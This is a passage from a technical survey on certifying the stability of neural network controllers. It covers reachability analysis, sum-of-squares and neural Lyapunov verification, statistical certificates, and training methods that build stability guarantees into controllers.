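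| Reach-SDP (Hu and colleagues) | Polytope or ellipsoid | One SDP per face or ellipsoid at each step | 6 states, 64 neurons |

### Joining a reachable set to a certified ellipsoid

A reachable set covers only finitely many steps, while the ellipsoid from a local sector test covers all future time but may be small. An engineer can combine them:

1. Certify an ellipsoid around the equilibrium with an LMI.
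2. Choose a larger starting set and compute its reachable sets step by step.
3. Stop when a reachable set lies entirely inside the ellipsoid.

Every trajectory from the starting set then enters the ellipsoid and converges, so the starting set belongs to the region of attraction.

Reachable sets can enlarge the certified region, as the undisturbed loop x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x) shows. With the controller written as two neurons, the sector test certified convergence only for |x| < 1.51. The first seven exact images of the interval from −4 to 4 have half-widths of 3.80, 3.56, 3.28, 2.93, 2.53, 2.04 and 1.49. The seventh lies inside the certified interval, so the loop converges from every state with |x| ≤ 4. The true limit for convergence is |x| = 5.0.

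Because an ellipsoid is convex, a polytope lies inside it if all the polytope's corners do. Checking the corners is easy for a polygon, but a 12-dimensional box has 4,096 of them. Harapanahalli and colleagues point out that combining reachable sets with an invariant set also extends safety guarantees to infinite time, provided the invariant set contains no dangerous states.

Both parts of the proof must describe the same loop, with the same plant and control period. Uncertain blocks with memory, such as delays, complicate the proof. The ellipsoid for such a plant is computed assuming that the block starts at rest, but by the time the trajectory reaches the ellipsoid, the block has been active for several steps. Static neurons don't cause this problem, because the filters used in their constraints can restart from zero at any step. If a disturbance persists, a robustly invariant set replaces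 the ellipsoid, and the combined proof establishes ultimate boundedness.

### The 2026 ARCH competition

ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, runs an annual friendly competition with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The benchmarks test whether a loop reaches a goal or avoids danger within a fixed time, so a positive result does not prove stability.

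In most of the benchmarks, the network reads the state at regular intervals and the plant holds each action until the next reading. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools took to verify some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | States | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
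| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 | 135 | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 | 3,466 | not verified |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | not verified | not verified | not verified |

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting set was shrunk to 1 per cent of its width in each of six directions, or a trillionth of its original volume.

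In the docking benchmark, a controller trained by reinforcement learning must keep the spacecraft below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulations look stable, but the reachable set CORA computes grows too large over the 40 seconds to prove anything. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. A cart that balances a pole is also hard to verify, probably because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the overestimate of the reachable set grows with each action. CORA verified the cart system after the starting set was cut to 40 per cent of its width in each of four directions, or 2.6 per cent of its volume.

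The fourth tool, immrax, uses interval embeddings and assumes that the network acts continuously. It verified a cruise controller in 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.5 to 3.2 seconds for the others. The other tools proved that the single pendulum reaches its target range in time when the network acts every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found a trajectory that arrives too late when the same network acts continuously.

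The tools verified and refuted essentially the same benchmarks as in 2025, but JuliaReach became much faster, cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

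## Searching for other Lyapunov functions and verifying them

A quadratic V certifies an ellipsoid, which reaches equally far from the equilibrium in opposite directions, but a region of attraction may not. For example, the system

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(3 + x)

converges to zero exactly when it starts between −3 and 1. With V = x², the largest certified interval is from −1 to 1, which is half of the region. The loss grows quickly with the number of states. Six independent copies of this equation have a six-dimensional box as their region of attraction, and the largest ellipsoid centred on zero fills about 0.13 per cent of it.

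A polynomial of degree four covers the whole interval:

V = x² + 0.5x³ + 0.075x⁴

Its slope is x(2 + 1.5x + 0.3x²), and the bracket is always positive, so V rises in both directions from zero. It reaches 1.575 at both −3 and 1, so the set V < 1.575 is exactly the region of attraction. Inside it, V falls along every trajectory except the one at rest, because

dV/dt = −x²(1 − x)(3 + x)(2 + 1.5x + 0.3x²)

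### Sums of squares

The bracket is positive because it equals 0.3(x + 2.5)² + 0.125. A polynomial that equals a sum of squared polynomials is a *sum of squares* (SOS), so it is never negative. To find such a sum, a computer searches for a positive semidefinite matrix Q such that the polynomial equals m'Qm, where m is a vector of products of the variables, such as 1, x and x². This search is an SDP. Some nonnegative polynomials in several variables are not sums of squares, so the search can fail even when the inequality is true.

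To prove a decrease only inside a region, describe the region by an inequality d(x) ≥ 0 and require

−dV/dt − s(x)d(x) to be SOS, with s(x) also SOS

This is the S-procedure with a polynomial weight instead of a constant one. In the example, d = (1 − x)(3 + x), and s = x²(2 + 1.5x + 0.3x²) makes the difference exactly zero.

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, apply this to neural controllers. They treat the output of each neuron as an extra variable. The three conditions that define a ReLU neuron are polynomial, so an SOS program can use them directly, each with its own polynomial multiplier. Tanh is not a polynomial, so they replace it with a local sector constraint, or with two overlapping sectors if the input range is wide. A second SOS program then finds the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the region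 where V decreases.

Their first plant is a Duffing oscillator, a damped mass on a spring whose force includes a cubic term. With a four-neuron ReLU controller, they proved convergence from every starting state using a V of degree four. When they linearized the plant and put a sector constraint on the cubic term, they could verify stability only within a circle of radius 0.2. Another plant has three states and is unstable without control. With a controller of 25 tanh neurons, even a quadratic V gave a stability region close to the true one, which they found by exhaustive search.

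For a pendulum with a 1 newton-metre torque limit, Newton and Papachristodoulou used a V of degree four to certify a much larger region than Pauli and colleagues did with Zames-Falb tests on a linearized plant. When they let the pendulum's length take any value between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, a quadratic V still proved that the upright position is stable, but they checked it only for angles up to 0.1 radians.

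### How the cost grows

For a polynomial of degree 2d in N variables, the matrix Q can have up to (N + d)!/(N! d!) rows. With two states and 64 neurons, N is 66, so Q can have up to 67 rows at degree two, 2,278 at degree four and 52,394 at degree six. Slope constraints between every pair of neurons add 2,016 inequalities.

Discrete time makes this worse because substituting the plant's equations into V to get V(x⁺) raises the degree. For the Duffing oscillator, a V of degree four has a time derivative of degree six, but V(x⁺) has degree 12. With two states and four neurons, the matrix grows from 84 rows to 924. Newton and Papachristodoulou found the discrete-time program too large to verify global stability.

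In *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) keep the degree low by treating the next state and the next neuron outputs as separate variables, which doubles the number of variables. V can also depend on the neuron outputs, so it can take a different form on each linear piece of a ReLU network. They note that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even for a loop with a single neuron, so no method is likely to be fast on every problem.

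They also point out an easy mistake with local SOS programs. The system x⁺ = 2x is unstable, but the function V = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5 is never negative and decreases at every step that starts with 0 < |x| ≤ ½. It decreases because it has a local maximum at zero and the state moves away from zero. A valid proof also requires either that V has its minimum at the equilibrium or that one of its sublevel sets contains the equilibrium and fits inside the tested region.

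Their own algorithm treats the region as an unknown. It starts from a small ellipsoid based on the linearized loop and alternates between two SDPs, each of which returns an invariant set at least as large as the previous one. They ran it on the ReLU network described earlier, which imitates model predictive control. After seven rounds, the certified region included some states for which the original controller has no feasible plan.

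### The learner-verifier loop

A neural network can represent far more shapes of V than a polynomial of low degree, but training only tests the Lyapunov conditions at sample states. A *learner-verifier loop* turns the trained function into a proof:

1. The learner adjusts V, and often the controller too, until the conditions hold at every state in a training set.
2. A search looks for a state that violates the conditions. A quick gradient search usually goes first, and a verifier takes over when it finds nothing.
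3. The learner adds any violating state to the training set and trains again.
4. The loop ends when the verifier proves that the region contains no violation.

Suppose the learner proposes V = x² + 0.5x³ for the system at the start of this section. At x = −2, V increases at a rate of 12, so the search returns that state. Adding 0.065x⁴ removes this violation but leaves another near −2.9. Adding 0.075x⁴ instead leaves no violations between −3 and 1.

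The guarantee depends only on the final check, not on how the learner found V. But the loop of training and checking may never finish. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that without a good starting point, states that violate the conditions accumulate faster than training can remove them.

### Three kinds of verifier

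Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, credit the main approaches to three groups. Chang et al. (2019) used satisfiability solving, Dai et al. (2021) used mixed-integer programming, and Yang et al. (2024) used the verifier α,β-CROWN.

A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver decides whether any state satisfies a given formula. To prove that V decreases throughout a region, the solver must show that the region contains no state where V does not decrease. The solver dReal handles functions such as sin and tanh by allowing a small numerical tolerance, so the violations it reports may be false alarms, but its proofs are valid. SMT solving is often slow, especially for systems with many states or for regions close to the largest possible, according to *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*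 (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023).

Mixed-integer programming uses the ReLU encoding described earlier for both the controller and V. It is exact if the plant's model is also piecewise linear. *Hyperlyve* (2026) also certifies deep ReLU networks exactly, by enumerating their pieces in parallel.

*Branch and bound* divides the region into boxes and bounds the change in V over each. It discards the boxes where the bound proves a decrease and splits the others. α,β-CROWN uses CROWN's linear bounds for this.

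The amount of work verification takes depends on the margin by which the condition holds. The bracket 2 + 1.5x + 0.3x² has its smallest value, 0.125, at x = −2.5. Interval arithmetic can prove that it is positive on a piece centred there only if the piece is narrower than about 0.08. A bound that uses the slope at the centre and a limit on the second derivative succeeds on a piece 1.29 wide. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) applies this idea to networks whose architecture limits their higher derivatives.

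### The difficulty at the origin

The state does not move at the equilibrium, so the margin by which V decreases is zero there and tiny at nearby states. Any overestimate therefore makes the bound positive on every box that contains the equilibrium, no matter how small the box is. In the polynomial example, factoring out x² avoids this, but a neural network has no such factor.

Small training errors can also make the condition false near the equilibrium. For dx/dt = −x, the function V = x² is valid. If a network instead learns V = x² + 0.01x, the minimum moves from 0 to −0.005, and V increases along trajectories that start between −0.005 and 0.

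There are three common remedies, and they prove different things:

- **Exclude a small ball.** Every trajectory from the certified sublevel set reaches the ball. It may leave again, and nothing proves that it converges or that the equilibrium is stable. Long and colleagues exclude a ball for policies trained by reinforcement learning, which often settle near the equilibrium instead of at it.
- **Exclude a small sublevel set, V ≤ c₁.** In continuous time, every trajectory enters this set and stays there, so the loop is ultimately bounded. In discrete time, a separate check must show that no single step from inside the set jumps out of the certified region.
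- **Add a local quadratic proof.** An LMI, or a bound on the second derivatives, certifies an ellipsoid around the equilibrium. If the ellipsoid contains the excluded set, the two proofs combine as they did for reachable sets, and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

Li and colleagues exclude a sublevel set and consider this sufficient for most practical purposes if the set is small enough. The Lyapunov benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* uses randomly chosen rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Verifying one ring proves only that V decreases in that ring. A proof of convergence requires verified rings that cover everything between the outer boundary and a set with its own local proof.

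### Training guided by Zubov's equation

Satisfying the Lyapunov conditions at sample states does not make the certified region large. Zubov's equation, which Harting and colleagues built into their models, can also serve as a training target. Liu and colleagues start from the integral

V(x) = ∫ ω(x(t)) dt

along the trajectory that starts at x, where ω is positive away from the equilibrium. For a suitable ω, this integral is finite exactly when x is in the region of attraction. The function W = tanh(aV), with a > 0, is then below 1 inside the region and equal to 1 outside. Simulated trajectories give values of W to learn from, and the equation gives a further condition to check at any state. The software tool *LyZNet* (2024) uses this approach.

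The choice of ω can determine whether the integral is finite. Every solution of dx/dt = −x³ converges to zero, but so slowly that with ω = x² the integral is infinite from every nonzero starting point. With ω = |x|^(5/2), the integral from a starting point x is 2√|x|.

In theory, the sublevel sets of W fill the region of attraction as the level approaches 1. But Zubov's equation makes W's rate of decrease proportional to 1 − W, so the margin for verifying the decrease vanishes at the region's edge as well as at the origin. Liu and colleagues report that in many examples they couldn't verify levels close to 1. A larger network approximates W better but takes longer to verify.

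Li and colleagues train the controller and W together. When the region fills little of the domain, random sampling rarely lands inside it. For their cart balancing a pole, the final region was less than 1 per cent of the training domain. They therefore choose half of the training states from inside the current estimate of the region and half from places where W is close to 1. They also enlarge the domain to include the farthest points that converging trajectories visit. Simulating each trajectory until it converges would be slow, so they simulate for a short time T and use the network's own value at the end:

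W(x) = tanh(a ∫ |x(t)|ᵖ dt + tanh⁻¹ W(x(T)))

The integral runs from 0 to T, which can be as short as 0.01 seconds. A second stage then removes the remaining violations with a learner-verifier loop. The regions of attraction had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. On the systems that could be formally verified, the paper's extension of α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal.

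*Certified training* reduces the verifier's upper bound on the violation over whole boxes of states, rather than the violations at sample states. The networks in the VNN-COMP benchmark come from CT-BaB, which combines certified training with branch and bound.

### Allowing V to rise temporarily

Requiring V to fall at every step excludes some functions that would still prove convergence, as the ReLU loop that needed a two-step comparison showed. Long and colleagues require only that a weighted average of V over the next M steps is below its current value. For the pendulum with M = 2, their condition is essentially

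0.2V(x₁) + 0.8V(x₂) < V(x₀)

where x₁ and x₂ are the next two states. A trajectory can leave the certified set for a while, so the set may not be invariant, but it still lies inside the region of attraction. They trained controllers together with their Lyapunov functions and verified them with α,β-CROWN. The table gives the volume of the certified region.

| System | States | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
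|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Two-dimensional quadrotor | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

With M = 3, the region more than doubled for the pendulum but grew by only about 10 per cent for the other two systems. Verification took longer because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state. Each value of M has its own trained controller, so part of the difference may come from the controllers rather than the test.

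### Statistical certification

A cheaper alternative is to estimate the worst violation from samples. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, start with a function V and a small sublevel set that another method has already certified. The remaining question is whether the largest value of dV/dt between this set and a larger sublevel set is negative. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Many random searches climb towards high values of dV/dt, with noise added to each move.
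2. The program divides the final values into blocks and keeps the largest value from each.
3. It fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, with location μ, scale σ and shape ξ. If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper endpoint at μ − σ/ξ, which estimates the true maximum.
4. Resampling the block maxima gives an upper confidence limit for the endpoint. The program accepts the region if this limit is negative and the distribution fits the data well.

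For example, μ = −0.5, σ = 0.1 and ξ = −0.5 give an endpoint of −0.3.

A 99 per cent confidence level means that, if the assumptions hold, about 99 in 100 repetitions of the procedure would give a limit at or above the true maximum of dV/dt. It is not the probability that a trajectory converges, or the share of starting states whose trajectories converge. If the limit is valid and negative, every trajectory from the region converges. If it is too low, V may increase at some states in the region, and the method does not estimate how many.

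The assumptions are demanding. The searches must run long enough for their samples to follow a particular long-run distribution. The maximum must occur at isolated points, without flat directions, and the blocks must be large. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that finite runs generally can't confirm the first assumption, and call the result a conditional statistical certificate. The confidence level also applies to a single region, so repeating the test to find the largest acceptable region increases the chance of accepting a bad one.

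The estimate also becomes very sensitive to ξ in high dimensions. The theory gives ξ = −2/N for an ordinary smooth peak with N states. With 500 states, ξ is −0.004, and the endpoint lies 250σ above μ. If the fit returned −0.008 instead, the endpoint would be 125σ above μ.

Zanotta and colleagues tested SCORE on the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a two-state system whose region of attraction is the inside of a closed curve. An SOS proof covered 95 per cent of the region. SCORE accepted 83 per cent with the same V at 99 per cent confidence, and 37 per cent with a simpler V.

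They then compared the number of states each method could handle in 10 minutes. Neural Lyapunov functions with SMT solvers handled 2 to 10, SOS handled 20, and SCORE handled 500 at a nominal confidence of 99.99 per cent. But the test system was linear, and solving a standard matrix equation can settle the stability of a 500-state linear system in seconds. The result shows that SCORE's sampling is fast, but not that it is reliable for nonlinear systems of that size.

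### Plants with random disturbances

Probability has a different role when the plant itself is random. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, study systems of the form

dX = f(X)dt + σ(X)dB

where B is Brownian motion, a model of continuous random noise, and σ(X) sets its strength in each state. The average rate of change of V is

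LV = ∇V'f + ½ trace(σ'(∇²V)σ)

where ∇²V is the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose LV is negative everywhere in the set V < c except at the equilibrium. A trajectory from x then stays in the set and converges with probability at least 1 − V(x)/c. The reason is that V falls on average, so the chance that it ever climbs from V(x) to c is at most V(x)/c. From a state with V(x) = 0.1c, the loop converges with probability at least 90 per cent. At the edge of the set, the guaranteed probability is zero.

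Su and colleagues use dReal to prove the condition on LV over the whole set, so the lower bound on the probability is also proved. The probability refers to the noise the plant will experience, whereas SCORE's confidence level refers to the samples the program happened to draw. The noise has to vanish at the equilibrium, so the method does not cover a pendulum in gusty wind.

The origin problem returns here, and the remedy is again a local quadratic function V. A neural function W shows that trajectories reach the set V ≤ c₁, and V shows that they converge from there without leaving the set V < c₂. The overall probability is at least

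(1 − W(x)/β)(1 − c₁/c₂)

where β is the highest verified level of W. If W(x) = 0.2β and c₁ = 0.1c₂, this is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent.

For a Van der Pol oscillator with noise, a network with three layers of 10 neurons gave a larger verified region than a quadratic or an SOS function. The region extends beyond that of the noise-free system, because noise sometimes pushes an escaping trajectory back. In simulations from one starting state, over 10 per cent of 10,000 trajectories converged. This percentage is a sampling estimate, unlike the lower bound that dReal verified.

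### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods. The sizes come from the examples above and in earlier sections, and are not hard limits.

| Method | Plant | Example size | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic V with an LMI | Linear, with uncertain blocks | 4 states, 64 neurons | Convergence from an ellipsoid |
| Sum of squares | Polynomial, or with polynomial bounds | 3 states, 25 neurons; 20 states without a network | Convergence from a sublevel set |
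| Neural V with an SMT solver | Most smooth plants | 2 to 10 states | Convergence to the excluded set, or to the equilibrium with a local proof |
| Neural V with branch and bound | Most smooth or piecewise linear plants | 6 states | Convergence to the excluded set, or to the equilibrium with a local proof |
| SCORE | Smooth plants | 500 states, linear | Convergence, with a confidence level that depends on the sampling assumptions |
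| Stochastic Lyapunov function with an SMT solver | Random noise that vanishes at the equilibrium | 2 states | A lower bound on the probability of convergence |

The LMI is the natural first choice for a nearly linear plant with a large network, because its matrices grow much more slowly with the number of neurons than those of an SOS program. SOS suits a polynomial plant with a small network, since it needs no training and handles the plant's nonlinearity exactly. For other plants with up to about six states, a neural V with branch and bound can certify much larger regions, but each new plant requires training. With more states, formal verification of a dense nonlinear system is usually too slow, though sampling can still reject a bad candidate quickly.

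## Training a controller that passes the test

Most of the tests so far apply to networks that are already trained. These networks often fail, either because the loop is unstable or because the test is too conservative to prove that a stable loop is stable. Ordinary training does little to prevent either outcome. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) rewarded networks for balancing a pendulum with little torque. The unconstrained networks soon reached almost the best possible score by producing no torque, which does not stabilize the pendulum.

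Instability can also go unnoticed during training. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to improve an existing controller for a linear plant whose optimal controller is close to instability. Some of the resulting loops beat the original controller over the 100-second training runs but diverged when the runs continued.

An obvious remedy is to make the LMI a constraint on training. The difficulty is that the weights then become unknowns too.

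### Why the joint problem is not convex

Take the one-neuron loop again, with an input weight d as well as the output weight k:

x⁺ = 0.9x − k tanh(dx)

With V = px², the LMI is

[−0.19p, λd − 0.9pk; λd − 0.9pk, pk² − 2λ] < 0

For a fixed network, the entries are linear in p and λ. If training can change d and k, the inequality contains the products pk, λd and pk². The terms pk and λd are *bilinear*, meaning linear in either factor only while the other is fixed.

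The solutions no longer form a convex set. With d = 1, the inequality holds for k = 0, p = 1, λ = 0.19 and for k = 1.8, p = 9, λ = 16.29, but not for their average, k = 0.9, p = 5, λ = 8.24. The loop with k = 0.9 is stable and passes the test with p = λ = 1, but a solver that moves in a straight line between the two solutions would pass through values that violate the inequality.

The set of stabilizing weights can itself be nonconvex, even when the plant and controller are linear, as Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) note in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*. For the two-state plant x⁺ = u with u = Kx, both K = [0, 4; 0, 0] and K = [0, 0; 4, 0] bring every state to zero in two steps. Their average, [0, 2; 2, 0], is not stabilizing because it doubles some states at every step.

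### Changing the variables

New unknowns can remove the products. Let q = 1/p and μ = 1/λ, and replace the weights with y = dq and z = kμ. The inequality is then equivalent to

[q, −y, 0.9q; −y, 2μ, −z; 0.9q, −z, q] > 0

This is linear in q, μ, y and z, so it is an LMI. Solving it gives the weights d = y/q and k = z/μ. Averaging the two earlier solutions in these variables gives d = 1 and k ≈ 0.02, which is a certified controller.

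With several states and neurons, q becomes the matrix P⁻¹ and μ becomes the diagonal matrix Λ⁻¹. Multiplying the weights between neurons by a diagonal matrix keeps zero weights at zero, so a feedforward network stays feedforward.

If the controller measures only part of the state, y can no longer take every value. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore give the controller an internal state as large as the plant's and adapt a change of variables developed for linear controllers in the 1990s. For a fixed description of the plant's uncertainty, their LMI has a solution exactly when some controller of this form has a quadratic certificate. The change of variables makes the constraint convex, but the reward is still a complicated function of the weights, so training still needs gradient steps.

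### Alternating reward steps and projections

A gradient step that raises the reward may move the weights outside the certified set. If it does, a *projection* replaces them with the nearest certified weights, found by solving an SDP.

Gu and colleagues use an approximation to make this SDP convex. Their condition contains 1/q, which they replace with a tangent line at the previous solution p̄:

1/q ≥ 2p̄ − p̄²q

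The inequality holds because the difference between the two sides is (1 − p̄q)²/q. The condition with the smaller right-hand side therefore implies the original one. The approximation is exact at q = 1/p̄, so the last certified controller remains a solution. Each projection then moves the tangent point to the new solution.

Gu and colleagues tested this on six partially observed plants, including a cart balancing a pole and a model of the New England power grid. The projected controllers produced converging trajectories on all six. With controllers trained by ordinary policy gradient, the loop diverged from some starting states on every plant except a vehicle that is stable without control.

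Junnarkar and colleagues use the exact change of variables instead. Each round of their algorithm has up to four steps:

1. A reinforcement learning step changes the weights to improve the reward.
2. An SDP looks for P and Λ that certify the new weights. If it finds them, the round ends.
3. Otherwise, a second SDP projects the controller onto the certified set in the new variables, which gives a new P and Λ.
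4. With this P and Λ fixed, a third SDP finds the certified weights closest to those from step 1.

In the one-neuron loop with d = 1, suppose a reward step raises k from 1 to 1.5. The old values p = λ = 1 certify only gains between 0.46 and 1.34, but λ = 1.54 certifies the new gain, so step 2 accepts it. If the reward step raises k to 2.1, no certificate exists and the projection must bring k below 1.9. Step 4 is necessary because controllers that are close in the new variables can have very different weights. For example, averaging k = 0 and k = 1.8 in those variables gave k = 0.02.

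The time the projection takes grows with the sixth power of the combined number of states and neurons, so doubling both makes it take about 64 times as long. All of this work happens during training, and the finished controller does not solve any SDPs.

On the pendulum, a certified controller with 16 tanh neurons used a tenth of the control effort (the sum of squared torques) of a linear controller with the same guarantee. The table shows the neural controller's average cost, scaled so that 1 is the worst possible, when Junnarkar and colleagues varied one setting at a time.

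| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons: 8, 16, 32 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Reward steps per projection: 1, 5, 20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The largest network did worst because its training became unstable. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, since the standard configuration's score varied between 0.02 and 0.05 across experiments.

The certificate is regional because its sector bound for sin θ holds only up to 180 degrees. It also applies only to a controller that acts continuously, not to the version that runs in discrete time steps.

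A variant that takes less computation replaces the SDPs with a penalty on violations of the matrix inequality. It matched the projection method early in training on the pendulum, but earned only about a quarter as much reward on a cart carrying a flexible rod. With smaller penalties, the controllers earned more reward on the cart but failed the final check.

### Training for a stability margin

Aviation regulators express robustness requirements as margins, such as the amount by which the actuator's gain can be wrong before the loop becomes unstable. A *phase margin* is the corresponding limit on how far a sinusoidal control signal can lag. A loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable under a tiny error in both at once, and the disk margin covers this case. It multiplies the control signal by a complex number

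f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ)/(1 − ½(1 + σ)δ), with |δ| < α

The magnitude of f is the gain error and its angle is the phase error. The number α sets the size of the disk of allowed errors, and σ shifts the disk towards higher or lower gains. The loop has the disk margin if it stays stable for every f in the disk.

In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar and colleagues require α = 0.353 and σ = 0. The loop must then tolerate any gain between 0.70 and 1.43 times the nominal value, or a phase error of up to 20 degrees. At 10 radians per second, a 20-degree phase error corresponds to a delay of about 0.035 seconds. In the LMI, δ becomes an uncertain block with an L2 gain below α, so the guarantee also covers nonlinear errors and errors that change over time.

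Training again alternates between a reward step and a projection. The multiplier for the uncertain block still appears in products with the other unknowns, so the projection keeps it fixed, but the check before each projection can change it.

On the cart with the flexible rod, where the highest possible reward was 4,000, the average results were approximately as follows.

| Controller | Reward | Guaranteed margin |
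|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained networks | 3,000 | none |
| Certified network, 16 neurons | 2,250 | α = 0.353 |
| Certified linear controller | 1,500 | α = 0.353 |

The guarantee reduced the reward by a quarter, but the certified network still earned 50 per cent more than the linear controller with the same margin. In the dissipativity experiments, which used the same cart and reward function, the unconstrained networks did not stabilize the cart, so some of the extra reward may be available only to unstable loops. If so, the guarantee removes less than a quarter of the reward that a stable loop could earn. Junnarkar and colleagues tested only one value of α, so we do not know how quickly the reward falls as the margin grows.

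The margin applies to a simplified model with a rigid rod, although training used a simulation with a flexible rod. In the dissipativity experiments, an added uncertain block accounted for this difference because it was large enough to include the flexible rod's response.

### Controllers that are stable for all weights

Training needs no projection if every possible set of parameters gives a stable loop. In the one-neuron loop with d = 1, the certified gains lie between −0.1 and 1.9. Writing

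k = 0.9 + tanh(s)

keeps k in that range for every number s, so ordinary gradient descent on s can never leave the certified set.

*Recurrent equilibrium networks* (RENs) extend this idea to networks with memory. The method builds a positive definite matrix from free parameters and computes the weights from its blocks, so a stability LMI holds automatically. The network is then incrementally stable at an exponential rate, a property called *contraction*. Evaluating the network can involve solving an equation at every time step, which is slow for large models.

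A stable network can still destabilize a plant, as u = −3 tanh(x) does in the one-neuron loop. The *Youla parameterization*, which dates from the 1970s, avoids this by changing the network's input. It requires a controller that already stabilizes the plant, and an observer that predicts each measurement. The network receives only the prediction errors, and its output is added to that controller's action.

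For example, consider the unstable plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, where w is a disturbance and the controller measures x exactly. The prediction 1.2x + u is wrong by exactly w, whatever the action was. With u = −x + Q, where Q is the network's output, the loop becomes

x⁺ = 0.2x + Q + w

Q depends only on past disturbances, so it does not create a new feedback loop. Any stable network can therefore serve as Q without destabilizing the system, however large its gain. *Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) combines this structure with RENs, so every controller in the search space gives a contracting closed loop.

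Barbara and colleagues prove that, for linear plants, the structure can represent every controller whose closed loop is contracting and has a finite Lipschitz constant. The same is true for nonlinear plants if the controller has an exact model of the plant and exact values for its full state.

If the model is inaccurate, Q's output affects its input again. If the true coefficient in the example is 1.3, the prediction error also contains 0.1x, and a linear Q with a gain above 7 makes the loop unstable. Nonlinearity combined with an unknown disturbance can have a similar effect. In one of the paper's examples, a constant disturbance keeps two trajectories from converging even though the plant, observer and network are all contracting. For such cases, Barbara and colleagues prove only that trajectories converge to within a distance proportional to the size of the disturbance.

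They also trained controllers for a linearized cart and pole whose pole mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant kept the loop stable over the whole range, with performance close to that of a similar linear controller designed for the true mass. A network without this guarantee, which received the measurements instead of the prediction errors, performed well for most masses, but the loop became unstable for light poles.

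### Correcting each action

Another approach leaves the network unrestricted and corrects its output. In *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (2021), Donti and co-authors add a final layer that projects each action onto a set of stabilizing actions. According to Gu and colleagues, the method is for plants whose full state the controller observes.

For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with V = x², one could require |x| to shrink by at least 10 per cent per step. At x = 1, this allows any action between −2.1 and −0.3. If the network outputs 0.5, the layer changes it to −0.3. The loop is then stable whatever the weights are, and training can account for the correction by differentiating through the layer.

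If the plant is linear in the action and V is quadratic, the allowed actions form a convex set, so the correction is a small optimization problem. The controller has to solve it at every time step, including after training. The set must also never be empty. If the motor limits the action to |u| ≤ 1, no action meets the requirement once |x| exceeds 3.3, so the guarantee can only cover states within that range.

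### Adversarial training

The projection methods replace sin θ and every neuron with quadratic constraints, which makes them conservative. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, keep quadratic constraints only for the unknown part of the plant. They train the controller together with a function

V(x) = x'Px·(1 + c·tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0)))

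where ψ is a neural network and c is 0.25 or 0.5. The factor in brackets is always positive, so V is too, except at the origin. For an L2 gain of at most γ from the disturbance d to the output e, training aims to satisfy two conditions at every state with V(x) ≤ ρ and for every allowed disturbance:

V(x⁺) ≤ ρ and V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ γ²|d|² − |e|²

The method solves SDPs to find a starting controller and P, but solves none during training. Instead, as in the learner-verifier loop, each round trains on violations that a gradient search finds. Another term in the training objective rewards a larger sublevel set. After training, α,β-CROWN verifies the conditions for the largest ρ it can.

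The plant is a pendulum whose motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. The controller has eight ReLU neurons and two internal states. One experiment requires an L2 gain of at most 100, and the other requires stability despite actuator errors of up to 25 per cent. The table gives the area of the certified region in angle and angular velocity, and the total computation time.

| Method | L2 gain: area | Time | Actuator error: area | Time |
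|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI test | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN, no training | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Training V only | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
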